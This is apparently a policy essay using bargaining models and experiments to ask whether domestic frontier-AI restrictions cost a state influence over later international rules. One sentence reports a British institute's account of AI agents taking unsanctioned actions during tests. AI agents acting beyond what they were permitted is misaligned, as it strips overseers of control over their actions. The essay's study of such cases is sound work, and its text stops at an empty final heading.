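# Does restricting frontier AI at home cost a state its say in later international rules?

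## What the question asks and how a state comes to have a voice

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them, but they affect people in every country. Governments have agreed on some international texts about AI, including a 2024 Council of Europe convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but no treaty yet limits what developers may train or how fast. A worried government can still act alone by ordering developers on its territory to disclose what they are doing, test before they release, slow down or stop.

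People disagree about how such an order affects the government's influence over later international rules. The forfeiture claim is that a state which restricts its own development loses voice, meaning the ability to move the content of an international rule towards what it prefers. The authority claim is that the state gains voice, because its example is credible or because others copy its rules. Few politicians or companies make either claim in exactly this form. Most talk about something related, such as national security or market share.

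### The dispute as politicians and companies put it

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the developer of the Claude models, starts from the premise that the political systems that produce the most advanced AI will shape the rules and norms for how everyone develops and uses it. The paper sketches two futures. In the favourable one, Washington tightens its controls on chip sales to China, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, and democracies use that time to set the rules. The lead also attracts allies to the coalition that sets norms and gives the United States leverage to get Beijing to cooperate on AI governance. In the unfavourable future, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and authoritarian governments shape the norms.

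This is an argument for having a lead, but not quite one against domestic limits. Anthropic warns that a neck-and-neck race would make governments reluctant to regulate at all. The forfeiture claim follows from its paper only if a domestic limit would use up the lead. A reporting duty might delay a laboratory by a few days, while a long halt might eliminate the lead entirely. Anthropic sells frontier models and would profit from several of the policies it recommends, which is a reason to check its argument with some care.

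The American government came closer to the forfeiture claim in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The next day, reporters asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. He replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Within days he also called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, as Hsiao reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026).

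House Speaker Mike Johnson took the same position in a milder tone. He wanted Congress to resist any "emergency moratorium", Phifer wrote in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (2026). Two days later, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he told reporters that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. He also rejected a transnational agency for AI. Neither man mentioned a say in future rules. The connection is only implied, in that Johnson expected Trump and President Xi Jinping to make commitments to each other when they met that month, and he presumably wanted Trump to arrive with the American edge intact.

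McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, had already spelled out the steps that the politicians skipped. They argue that the United States leads in AI, and that many governments that build little of their own still want a say in the rules. If Washington accepts new limits, its rivals will use the time to catch up or overtake it. Illiberal states will break any agreement and use the negotiations to weaken norms they dislike. Eventually, China will decide how AI develops. McBride and Thierer favour dialogue but think it foolish for the United States to "tie its own hands" with formally binding constraints. Their argument is about treaties, but it applies equally to a limit that Congress imposes alone, and perhaps more strongly, since rivals would then have promised nothing in return.

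European institutions have made the authority claim officially. When the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, the Council of the EU called it the first law of its kind in the world and said it could set a global standard, a statement that *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025) treats as typical self-congratulation. The European Commission wrote that its rules gave Europe a leading role in setting the "global gold standard". Both statements draw on the idea of a Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread abroad either because firms apply them everywhere or because other states copy them. However, European governments are not this confident about every kind of restraint. Hsiao notes that they, too, answered Amodei by saying that halting AI was not an option.

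*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) challenges the forfeiture claim more modestly, by questioning whether giving up regulation to win a race brings much national security. It argues that every major player professes support for responsible AI, but that fear of falling behind makes them defer or dilute concrete constraints. If so, there may be no international rules for a state to write, even if it keeps its lead for that purpose.

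Reactions in China raise doubts about the authority claim. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times, Qi (2026) presented the views of Chinese experts who saw both the call to slow down and the refusal to do so as ways of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said that American companies all want others to slow down while they keep running. State media are a poor guide to what Chinese negotiators would accept, and Ma was judging a proposal that came with a request for tighter chip controls, not an enacted law. Still, announcing restraint evidently does not guarantee credit from a rival.

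### What counts as a unilateral constraint

A unilateral constraint is a binding limit that a state puts on its own developers without waiting for other states to do the same. This definition excludes voluntary measures, such as company promises and the executive order of June 2026, under which American firms choose whether to let the government review their new models (described in Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). It also excludes a pause that two governments negotiate and carry out together, though people often argue as if such a pause were unilateral. The blog post *Every Debate On Pausing AI* parodies this confusion with a dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing an enforceable agreement with China and the other keeps answering that America cannot pause alone.

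Constraints differ widely in how much they burden developers, and disclosure duties are the lightest. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties concern catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). California negotiates no treaties, but a national government could pass the same kind of law. Resistance to disclosure duties is weak. Johnson himself told reporters that he wanted independent auditors and transparency from developers.

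Testing before release goes further, because it lets an official hold back a finished product. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would require federal approval before a company deploys an advanced system, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). On its own, such a rule delays a company's income more than its research, because the company may keep training while it waits. Limits on pace slow the research itself. Amodei proposes a limit of this kind, since he wants companies to take longer over safety work but not to stop training models.

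The most severe grade of restriction is a halt, and the Sanders and Casar bill contains one as well. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on superintelligent systems and a pause on advanced development until a new federal agency has working rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The sponsors evidently regard a halt at home as compatible with a campaign abroad, as the authority claim holds. The bill has not become law.

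Restricting sales to other countries is different from restricting development at home. When the United States limits exports of advanced chips to China, it aims to hold back another country while American laboratories go on building. The seller may lose customers, but the United States gives up no frontier development, meaning the building of models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Export-control law can also be used against domestic developers, however. In June 2026 the White House blocked two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity guardrails. Garekar notes that it had to use export-control law because the country had no safety law written for AI. A measure should therefore be classified by whose work it stops, whatever statute the government cites.

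### Five sources of voice

A state's most direct source of voice is its ability to refuse a deal. The better a party's disagreement payoff, which is the negotiators' term for what it can expect if talks fail, the more it can demand. If the United States stayed out of the transnational agency that Johnson rejected, American companies could keep building, and the agency would have no control over much of frontier AI development. Anyone drafting the agency's charter therefore has reason to ask what the United States would accept.

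A state that controls a market gains influence abroad through the firms that sell there. In the account that Schwab and colleagues relay, companies rebuilt their systems for storing and processing personal data after the EU passed its data-protection law, and then saw little point in running a weaker version elsewhere. The EU needed many customers for this, but no leading technology companies of its own. It also needed sellers who wanted to stay in its market, and McBride and Thierer observe that numerous AI companies have declined to release models to European consumers.

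A state may instead control an input that others need. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Anthropic argues that without them Chinese chipmakers cannot produce enough good chips to challenge the American lead. A regime that depends on chip supply would have trouble ignoring the Netherlands, even though the country hosts no frontier developer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) applies this idea to a treaty under which states without a certified system of frontier regulation would lose the right to import advanced chips. Access to chips would then be the reason to accept the rules.

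Expertise gives a state a voice when negotiators do not know how to write a workable rule. Britain is the usual example. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) acknowledges that Britain lacks American influence over the industry, the EU's market power and China's economic weight, but points to its researchers and to the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain convened. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous behaviour, and in July 2026 it published an account of nineteen cases in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions during tests. Skill in designing rules can also give a state influence. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) attributes Singapore's influence to rules that are compatible with other countries' systems and that others can adopt in parts, and India's to mediating between groups of states with different expectations.

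Credibility from having acted first is harder to observe. A government whose own developers already admit outside inspectors can propose inspections abroad without being accused of demanding from others what it refuses at home. Ma's complaint about American companies shows what happens to a proposal without that backing. But acting first may not be enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a related problem, how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A credible commitment is difficult if everyone is certain that the United States alone will obtain the new capabilities, but more feasible if rivals are unsure about American capabilities and intentions. That analysis concerns restraint in using AI. A limit on building it may be easier to see from outside, though a rival would still have to rule out secret work.

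Frontier capability contributes very unevenly to these sources. It does most for the ability to refuse, because a state with the best models loses least if talks collapse. It also helps with expertise, though Britain has gained a good deal by testing models that others built. The EU's market and Dutch chipmaking machines depend little on it. Holding back earns a state credibility only if it could have raced, but doing so also reduces its capability. A strict domestic limit could therefore weaken a state's influence in one respect and strengthen it in another. The United States and China have more to lose from such a limit than middle powers, meaning other states with real diplomatic or industrial weight, because most middle powers have no frontier lead to give up.

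### Four questions for every case

Many states have restricted themselves before a treaty existed, in fields from weapons to telecommunications. We can compare these cases with one another and with AI by asking four questions about each.

1. What did the state give up, and could it resume? A country that pauses training but keeps its chips, data centres and engineers retains latent capability, the skill, equipment and materials that would let it start again. Its threat to walk away from a bad deal survives for some time. A country that lets its engineers emigrate has made a much larger sacrifice.

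2. Which sources of voice did it keep? If a state restrained itself and remained influential, the explanation may lie in a market or an input that the restraint never touched.

3. Was it present when negotiators settled the text? Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped to negotiate its AI convention, and none of them was African. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers only in 2025, Schwab and colleagues point out, after the text was final. No amount of good example at home could have changed the wording by then.

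4. Did the text carry the state's preference, and did the most capable states join? A treaty can match a government's wishes and still bind nobody who matters. China declined to sign even a nonbinding blueprint on the military use of AI, an episode that McBride and Thierer cite as a warning. A match between text and preference can also be a coincidence, if stronger states wanted the same thing for reasons of their own.

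### Why the cases mislead

People remember famous treaties and forget initiatives that went nowhere. Suppose twenty governments restrain themselves first, and three of them later get the treaty they want. A historian who starts from a list of treaties finds those three, sees that restraint came first each time, and concludes that it works, even though it was followed by the desired treaty in only three of twenty cases. Even that rate doesn't show whether restraint helped unless it is compared with the rate among states that did not restrain themselves.

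Schwab and colleagues handle a similar problem in their survey of AI law in twenty jurisdictions by counting the confirmed absence of a rule as data, just as they count a rule. One of their more useful findings is that no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The equivalent for diplomatic history would be a list of governments that acted first and gained nothing, which is hard to compile because few people wrote about them.

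States also tend to restrain themselves when they have little to lose by it. A government may renounce a weapon it could not have built, or one its generals did not want. If it keeps its influence, that is only weak evidence that a state with a great deal to lose would keep its own. In AI, according to Schwab and colleagues, even Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada had trained no model above California's threshold by July 2026, so France or Canada could have banned training at that scale without stopping anything its own companies had yet done. It may also be a mistake to credit restraint when a superpower gives up a programme and then dominates the treaty talks, because superpowers dominate most talks anyway.

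Nuclear agreements may also be easier to verify than AI agreements. McBride and Thierer argue that inspectors could monitor nuclear agreements because the goal was clear and the components were scarce, costly or hard to move. In their view, checking an AI agreement would probably require deep access to models and proprietary code that companies and governments want to keep secret. A nuclear case can therefore show how a state without weapons won concessions, but not whether anyone could verify a comparable AI agreement.

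## What bargaining models say about acting before an agreement

Economists have studied restraint before a treaty mainly in the case of pollution. A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, and it may later have to negotiate with countries that did nothing. AI resembles pollution in that models built in one country can endanger people in others. Unlike pollution, though, a lead in AI might give a country power over its neighbours.

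### How two parties divide a deal

Bargaining models usually start from a rule that the mathematician John Nash derived in 1950. The economist Rüdiger Pethig explains it in his chapter of Siebert's *Global Environmental Resources* (1982), a volume on protecting the ozone layer. Nash set four requirements for a bargain. The parties leave no joint gain unused, and parties in identical positions get identical results. The outcome stays the same if either side's welfare is measured in different units, or if options the parties would not have chosen are removed. Nash proved that the only division meeting all four requirements is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs.

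If the parties can divide a fixed total as they like, each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. The surplus is the value of the agreement minus both disagreement payoffs. For an agreement worth 100 between states A and B, with disagreement payoffs a and b:

A's share = a + (100 − a − b)/2 = 50 + (a − b)/2

The split depends only on the difference between the two sides' payoffs if talks fail. A therefore gains as much from lowering B's payoff by 10 points as from raising its own by 10.

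Suppose state A is considering a halt to frontier AI development and state B is its rival. A's share is how closely the eventual rules match what A wants, so it roughly measures A's say in them. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates.

| What A does before the talks | Payoffs without a deal (A, B) | Surplus | Split (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps building | 30, 30 | 40 | 50/50 |
| Halts for good | 10, 30 | 60 | 40/60 |
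| Halts, but can resume at a cost of 5 | 25, 30 | 45 | 47.5/52.5 |
| Halts for good, which also makes B safer | 10, 40 | 50 | 35/65 |
| Halts for good, which convinces B that the danger is real | 10, 10 | 80 | 50/50 |

If A halts permanently, its disagreement payoff falls by 20 and its share falls by 10. The forfeiture claim is therefore right in this case, though A keeps most of its say. If A can resume, and its disagreement payoff falls by only 5 as a result, its share falls by 2.5. A does worst when its halt also raises B's disagreement payoff, for instance because B no longer has to fear A's AI models, since this strengthens B's bargaining position.

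When the halt convinces B that the danger is real, B expects less from continuing to build alone, and A's share returns to 50, where it was before the halt. Persuading B therefore only makes up for the loss from halting, which is less than the authority claim implies. To come out ahead, A would have to persuade B and also keep the ability to resume. The payoffs without a deal would then be 25 for A and 10 for B, and A would get 57.5. A might also come out ahead if B's change of mind made the agreement itself worth more than 100, perhaps because B now accepts inspections that it used to refuse.

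The rule assumes that both sides know the payoffs and always reach a deal. Real talks sometimes fail, and a state that has halted permanently then gets 10 instead of 30, a much bigger loss than the table's last column suggests. The rule also assumes a fixed list of negotiators, but the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in his work on international communications that powerful states can decide who takes part.

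### Threats, and the freedom to carry them out

The disagreement payoffs are fixed in the table, but governments can influence them with threats. In Pethig's model, two countries pollute a shared atmosphere, and each announces before the talks how much it will emit if the talks fail. The best threat balances the harm to the other country against the harm to the country making it. Pethig assumes that governments carry out their threats, on the grounds that they would lose face and look unreliable if they backed down.

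A country's actual emissions when the talks begin then have no effect on the outcome. If it has cut them but can convincingly threaten to raise them again, it bargains as well as before. It loses, and the other country gains, only if it has bound itself not to raise them again and the cut is deep enough to rule out the threat it would have used. This can happen even when the original deal is still feasible, because the other country accepted that deal only under the threat. In the same volume, Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter worried that the United States had lost leverage in this way by banning most aerosols containing ozone-depleting gases.

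For AI, this suggests that how a law ends could affect a state's influence over later rules as much as how strict it is. A halt that expires after two years unless other states join lets a state keep threatening to resume, while a permanent ban gives up that threat. The threat also has to be believable, and a government that halts because it thinks superintelligence might kill its own citizens cannot easily threaten to build it. If that government values resuming at 10, its disagreement payoff is 10, even if its data centres could restart tomorrow. A ban like the one that Sanders and Casar propose would have this problem, but a disclosure duty would not, since nobody doubts that a state with such a duty would go on building.

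The forfeiture claim holds only if the restriction leaves the state worse off without a deal, and some restrictions do not. Pethig shows that a country can gain from a moderate cut in its own pollution even if it expects the other country to do nothing, because that pollution harms it too. Similarly, if compulsory testing prevented accidents at home and raised A's disagreement payoff from 30 to 35, A's share would rise to 52.5.

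### Why other states may do less

A cut in emissions can also change what other states do, even if nobody is negotiating. The classic treatment is Hoel (1991), *Global environmental problems*. *Unilateral actions* (Brandt, 2003) restates the model in terms of how much each country reduces its emissions. Each country benefits from the total reduction, but each further tonne brings a smaller benefit. It pays only for its own reductions, and each further tonne costs more. Without an agreement, a country reduces its emissions until the cost of cutting another tonne equals its own benefit from that cut.

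Now suppose A reduces by 10 tonnes more than its self-interest would justify.

1. The air is cleaner, so the last tonne that B was removing brings B a smaller benefit than before.
2. That tonne still costs B as much as ever, so B stops removing it, and perhaps a few others.
3. As B does less, its remaining reductions become cheaper at the margin and more worthwhile, so at some point it stops easing off.
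4. Total emissions fall, but by less than 10 tonnes.

If the benefit of an extra tonne falls at rate f as reductions grow, and its cost rises at rate r, B cancels a fraction f/(f + r) of A's effort. If the two rates are equal, B cancels half of it, and the world gains 5 tonnes. If the benefit doesn't fall at all, B cancels nothing.

According to Brandt, Hoel found that unilateral action may even increase total emissions when countries go on to bargain. The Nash rule suggests this can happen because A's early cut makes B better off without a treaty, so the treaty must offer B more to win its consent. If the countries do not pay each other in cash, the treaty has to give B a looser emissions target. Total emissions rise if B's target loosens by more than A's tightens. Hoel concluded that an environmental group might be unwise to press its government to cut emissions alone.

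In Hoel's model, one country acts for reasons outside its own costs and benefits, such as a wish to set a good example. Brandt objects that setting an example cannot have any effect in the model, because the other country responds only to the cleaner air. Zagonari (1998), in *International Pollution Problems*, examined a version where the countries interact over time. In one class of strategies, if one country does not care about the environment at all, pollution can be lower without cooperation than with it, but only if the other country cares a great deal about future generations and has a weak negotiating position. So a worried government with little leverage may sometimes do more good by acting than by bargaining, at least if it judges the result by total pollution.

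AI rivals may not offset each other's restraint in this way. If B worries about the total number of dangerous systems in the world, A's halt gives it room to build a few more. But if B is hurrying mainly because it fears A, a slower A would give it less reason to hurry. B's laboratories might also slow down, whether or not their government wants them to, if they learn by copying A's models. Or B might see a chance to take the lead and speed up, which would be worse than anything in Hoel's basic model, where the other country never offsets the whole cut.

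### Why states hold back before talks

So far A has acted without thinking much about later negotiations. Governments that expect to negotiate have reasons to show less restraint. In Beccherle and Tirole (2010), *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, two regions choose their policies now and bargain over emissions later. The early policy, which might be how many buildings to convert to clean heating, affects how expensive later cuts will be.

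Beccherle and Tirole find three reasons a region may invest too little in clean equipment before an agreement. The first is brinkmanship. A region that would pollute heavily if the talks failed makes failure worse for the other region and can extract more from it. This benefits strong bargainers most. The second is that a region's result depends partly on how it would fare without a deal. Without one, it would pollute more and clean equipment would be less useful to it, so it invests less. This affects weak bargainers most. The third applies when each extra tonne does more damage than the one before. A region that commits itself to pollute makes the other region's emissions more harmful, which pushes the other region to cut them.

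The table shows why brinkmanship is tempting. If A builds so aggressively that failure would leave B with 20 instead of 30, A's share rises from 50 to 55, although A's own disagreement payoff has not changed. If B does the same to A, they again split the 100 evenly, but both would be worse off than before if the talks collapsed. Beccherle and Tirole conclude that postponing a negotiation always leads to higher later emissions than an immediate deal would, and sometimes to higher emissions than no negotiation at all.

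*On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), a survey of climate-treaty models, describes a related difficulty called the hold-up problem. Suppose one country builds wind farms before the talks. It can then limit its emissions cheaply, so the countries that built none say it should accept a lower limit. In the basic version of the model, where countries have identical needs, the bargain gives every country the same amount of energy no matter who invested, so the country with wind farms pays for them alone but shares the advantage with everyone. Governments can foresee this, so they build less. If clean technology is expensive and lasts a long time, and many countries take part, everyone may end up worse off than if they had never planned to negotiate. Harstad cites a 2008 newspaper report in which leaders seeking concessions pointed out that countries like Denmark had a built-in advantage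 because they already relied more on renewable energy.

A state that has trained inspectors, set up a testing institute and got its companies used to both could comply with a strict AI treaty at little extra expense. By Harstad's logic, other states would ask it to accept a heavier burden than their own. Whether this means it has lost its say depends on what it wants. Pollution models are mostly about how the costs are divided. A government that restricted AI out of fear may want strict rules and be content to bear more of the costs, as long as other states are bound too. It could do badly by the models' measure and still get a treaty that reflects its preferences.

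Harstad's remedy is a long agreement. If a treaty fixes limits many years ahead, countries invest after they know their limits and needn't worry about getting a worse deal in the next round of talks because they invested. But nobody knows what the right limits will be decades from now. With AI, it would be hard to choose a technical limit that still made sense after even five years.

### When a costly cut persuades

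Brandt and Nannerup (2013), in *Unilateral actions as signals of high damage costs*, reach the opposite conclusion from Hoel by changing the assumption about what governments know. Hoel assumes that they have no private information, so a cut reveals nothing. Brandt and Nannerup assume that each government knows how much pollution will damage its own country, while the others can only guess. A government that expects severe damage can prove it by making a cut that a less worried government would not make. The others then accept tighter targets, and total emissions fall.

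This reversal rests on several assumptions. All countries must accept stricter treaty targets once they think one of them faces severe damage. The signaling country must gain more from the others' cuts than it loses from its own stricter target. All countries must also comply with the treaty and treat any country that didn't cut early as unworried. Brandt and Nannerup do not show that the gain always exceeds the loss, since that depends on the treaty. When it doesn't, a government would rather look unconcerned, so it cuts less than it otherwise would. Pethig had noticed the same temptation thirty years earlier, observing that when the science is uncertain, a country can play down the damage it expects and no one can prove that it is lying.

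Others will believe the signal only if an unworried government would lose by imitating it. Suppose being believed is worth 15 to a worried government and 5 to an unworried one, because the worried government values other countries' cuts more. A cut that costs 4 would not distinguish them, since both would make it. A cut that costs 8 would, because only the worried government would find it worthwhile. Neither would make a cut that costs 20. A sensible worried government would choose the cheapest cut that an unworried one would refuse, which here costs slightly more than 5. Brandt and Nannerup suggest that the EU's proposal to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 30 per cent may have been a signal of this kind.

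The same test applies to the AI policies of 2026. Amodei's call for slower progress was weak evidence that he feared AI, because he also asked for tighter chip controls, which an American who saw no danger in AI might want too. A halt to American training runs would be better evidence, because someone without that fear would have little reason to order one.

A's fear does not by itself show that B is in danger. Brandt and Nannerup assume that one country's damage reveals nothing about another's, whereas the table's last row, where B's own disagreement payoff falls, requires a danger that both countries share. Brandt's earlier model comes closer to this, though it deals with the cost of cutting emissions and not with the damage they do. In that model, countries face the same costs, and one of them finds out that these are low. It cannot prove this with documents, so it proves it by cutting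 emissions, and others follow because they learn that their own costs are low too. Brandt adds that the country that moves first tends to be the one that expects the strongest response from others, and that it probably expects too much, just as the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the object is worth. A government that is confident other countries will imitate its AI halt should perhaps consider whether it is too optimistic, given that no other government was confident enough to go first.

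Acting early can also hurt the chances of a good agreement when countries have private information. In Konrad and Thum (2014), *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information*, countries are unsure what it costs each other to cut emissions. A country that commits itself to large cuts in advance leaves less for a treaty to achieve, which makes an efficient agreement less likely. The same effect would appear in the table if A's halt made B much safer. If the payoffs without a deal were 10 and 60, the surplus would fall from 40 to 30 and A's share would fall to 25. A smaller surplus also leaves less room for error when each side has to guess what the other will accept.

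Keeping one's bargaining position conflicts somewhat with sending a convincing signal, because a halt that is easy to reverse may look like a gesture. But a signal can be costly without being permanent. If a state's companies give up a year of revenue and keep their engineers and chips, the rival sees a real loss, while the state's disagreement payoff may have changed very little because it depends on what the state can do next year. A state that wants to persuade others and still bargain hard is therefore better off giving up income than capability.

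### Should a leader save its lead?

Two arguments about timing lead to different conclusions. The first is that a state that leads in AI should not slow down early, because it will need its lead later. The most dangerous period probably comes when AI systems can do most AI research themselves. A leader that is two years ahead at that point can spend months on safety and still be ahead. If it has already used up those two years slowing down when models were less dangerous, it will have to give up either caution or its lead.

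MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give a version of this argument. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and they want to slow the fastest part. One way is for a leading power to build a strong lead and use it for stabilising measures during that period. They also think rules such as compulsory testing before release would probably need international agreement, because without it the rules might just help the countries that ignored them.

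Suppose A and B are bargaining over a total of 100. If A keeps building, its lead in two years will mean that A gets 40 and B gets 20 without a deal, and the Nash rule then gives A 60. If A slows down now and B draws level, each gets 30 without a deal and the Nash rule gives A 50, so the early slowdown has reduced A's say. But most of the argument concerns what happens if there is no deal. A neck-and-neck race might force both states to skip safety work, reducing each side's no-deal payoff to 15. The Nash rule would still split the total 50/50, even though both states would be in far more danger if the talks broke down.

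The argument is weaker if B will catch up within two years whatever A does, because A then cannot save its lead for later and may as well use some of it for safety now. The argument also assumes that A will slow down later. A government that refuses to slow down while it is comfortably ahead, when it has little to lose by doing so, may not slow down later under greater pressure.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

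The other argument is that states should make a deal while the outcome of the race is still uncertain, because the winner will no longer have a reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China promising that whichever of them reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both could prefer this to racing, because a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources is worth more to them than a 20% chance of having everything. This is true for anyone who values the first few per cent more than the last few. For instance, if a share x is worth √x, a guaranteed 20% is worth about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2.

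The starting payoffs of 30 and 30 are consistent with a race in which the winner gets 60, the loser gets nothing and each side is equally likely to win. Before the race, the Nash rule splits the 100 equally. If A has clearly won and the same deal is still available, the payoffs without a deal are 60 and 0, and the split is 80/20. If by then A can take all 100 without a deal, there is no surplus left to bargain over.

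If a unilateral halt reduces A's chance of winning to one in six, A can expect 10 without a deal and B can expect 50, so a deal would give A 30 and B 70. That is worse for A than any row of the table, because here everything A gives up goes to B. The argument from uncertainty therefore gives A a reason not to halt alone before the talks. It gives A an equally good reason not to wait until it has a decisive lead, since by then B will have little to offer and A will have little reason to listen. It favours holding talks early, while both rivals still think they might lose.

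A larger lead gets A better terms in a bargain, but it also means A needs a bargain less and B has less reason to trust A to keep its word. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep the American lead and negotiate later. MacAskill and Moorhouse try to reconcile the two aims by suggesting that the laggards might agree to let the leader stay ahead if it credibly commits to sharing power and benefits afterwards. They admit that such a commitment would be very hard to make credible. It would have to bind a state that might by then be stronger than all the others combined.

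### What one would have to know about AI

Which model fits better depends on how reversible a halt is, measured by how far a country falls behind for each month it stops and how long it then needs to catch up. Even a country that keeps its latent capability will fall behind if others keep advancing. The White House's block on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 was too brief to show how far a year-long halt would set a country back. The row with a 47.5/52.5 split is the better guide if a country can recover within months, and the row with a 40/60 split is better if it cannot.

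The response of rivals is harder to predict because it depends on why they are building AI. It would help to know whether Chinese laboratories slow down or speed up when American ones release less, and how much they rely on American models to make progress. Hoel's model fits if rivals relax their precautions because the world is a little safer. If they are building mainly out of fear of the Americans, they might slow down instead, and A would gain more from restraint than it lost. Different parts of the same government might also react differently, which none of these models allows for.

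Finally, signalling requires a government to know something about the danger that its rivals don't. This is plausible for a country with frontier developers, whose staff see what new models can do months before outsiders. It is much less plausible for a middle power that relies on published research. Even a government with such knowledge may not need to halt development to reveal it. Brandt assumes that countries cannot verify each other's information, so only a cut that hurts the country making it can convince the others. But governments can sometimes share AI test results directly, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done. If foreign experts can repeat such tests and get the same results, a government can show its rivals the danger while giving up far less than it would by stopping its own laboratories.

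## What experiments show about going first

In most bargaining models, admiration alone gives a country no reason to copy another's restraint. But real people do copy one another, and economists have measured how much by having volunteers, usually students, play games for money.

### Two games about restraint

In a public goods game, each player can keep some money or pay it into a common pot. Gächter and Renner (2014), in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, gave four players 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of them. A token in the pot thus returned 0.4 to the player who gave it up and 1.6 to the group as a whole. Each player would end with 20 if everyone kept everything, and with 32 if everyone paid in everything. A player who was alone in paying in all 20 would end with 8, while the others would get 28.

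In a public bad game, by contrast, selfish players cause harm instead of withholding a benefit. *Leadership and following in a public bad experiment* (van der Heijden and Moxnes, 2000) uses such a game to represent pollution. Five players each divide 20 tokens between two projects. The damaging project pays its investor 0.7 per token and the harmless one pays 0.4, but every token in the damaging project also takes 0.1 from each of the five players. The table shows what happens if each player puts all 20 tokens into one project or the other.

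| Players who choose the harmless project | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 |
| One | 0 | 6 |
| Two | 2 | 8 |
| Three | 4 | 10 |
| Four | 6 | 12 |
| All five | 8 | – |

A selfish player chooses the damaging project whatever the others do. Every token does the same harm, unlike the tonnes of pollution in Hoel's model, so selfish players would not react to someone else's restraint. If players do react, the cause must be something like fairness or imitation.

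In leadership experiments, one player chooses first and the others see that choice before making their own. The leader cannot reward or punish anyone. In the public bad game, the leader loses 0.2 on each token moved to the harmless project and recovers that loss only if each of the four followers moves at least half a token in response.

### How far others follow

In *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment*, Moxnes and van der Heijden (2003) asked whether countries that act alone inspire others to cut emissions. Twelve groups of five played ten rounds with a leader and ten without. Followers put about 15 per cent less into the damaging project when they had a leader, and the groups earned more in total.

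The leaders in that experiment worked for the experimenters, who had told them to set a very good example. Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023), in *Leading-by-example*, later reanalysed the data along with those of 13 other studies. By their averages, players without a leader put about 17 of their 20 tokens into the damaging project. Leaders put in about 3, and their followers put in only slightly less than players without a leader, about 15. By the payoff rule above, a leader who did this would earn 2.6 points a round instead of 4.5, while each follower would earn 6.2.

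*Leading by Example to Protect the Environment* (van der Heijden and Moxnes, 2011) reports a follow-up with 19 groups, in which leaders were picked at random from among the players. In one version, leaders gave up as much as anyone else would by choosing the harmless project, and in the other they gave up nothing. Leaders set better examples when leading was free, putting 10.6 tokens into the damaging project in the first ten rounds, compared with 14.8 when it was costly. But followers responded less to a free example. For each token a leader held back, a follower held back 0.08 tokens when leading was free and 0.20 when it was costly. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and followers invested about the same amount in both versions.

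Followers' stronger response to a costly example resembles Brandt and Nannerup's signalling model, but these leaders had no private information to reveal. Van der Heijden and Moxnes explain the response by a dislike of unequal outcomes, since followers who ignore a leader's sacrifice end up visibly better off than the leader. If governments react similarly, a Canadian ban on training models larger than any Canadian company has built would not impress them, though the same ban in the United States might have more influence. Even the stronger response, 0.20 of a token, is well short of the half token that would make leading worthwhile.

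A more extreme example may not achieve much more. Leaders in the 2003 experiment put 3 tokens into the damaging project, and leaders in the 2011 experiment put in almost 15 when restraint was costly. Yet in the first ten rounds their followers put in nearly the same amount, 15.4 in 2003 and 15.5 in 2011. Van der Heijden and Moxnes conclude that two nations going halfway would probably do more good than one going all the way. They are comparing separate experiments, so the evidence is suggestive at best, but it gives reason to doubt that a complete halt to AI training would inspire much more imitation than a moderate limit.

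Having a leader also made less difference in the second ten rounds than in the first, although followers still responded to changes in the leader's example. Leaders became less generous over time. Even those who could lead for free started by putting about 5 tokens into the damaging project and then drifted towards their followers' level. Van der Heijden and Moxnes suggest that countries could prevent this backsliding with irreversible treaties at each stage.

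### The wider record, including failures

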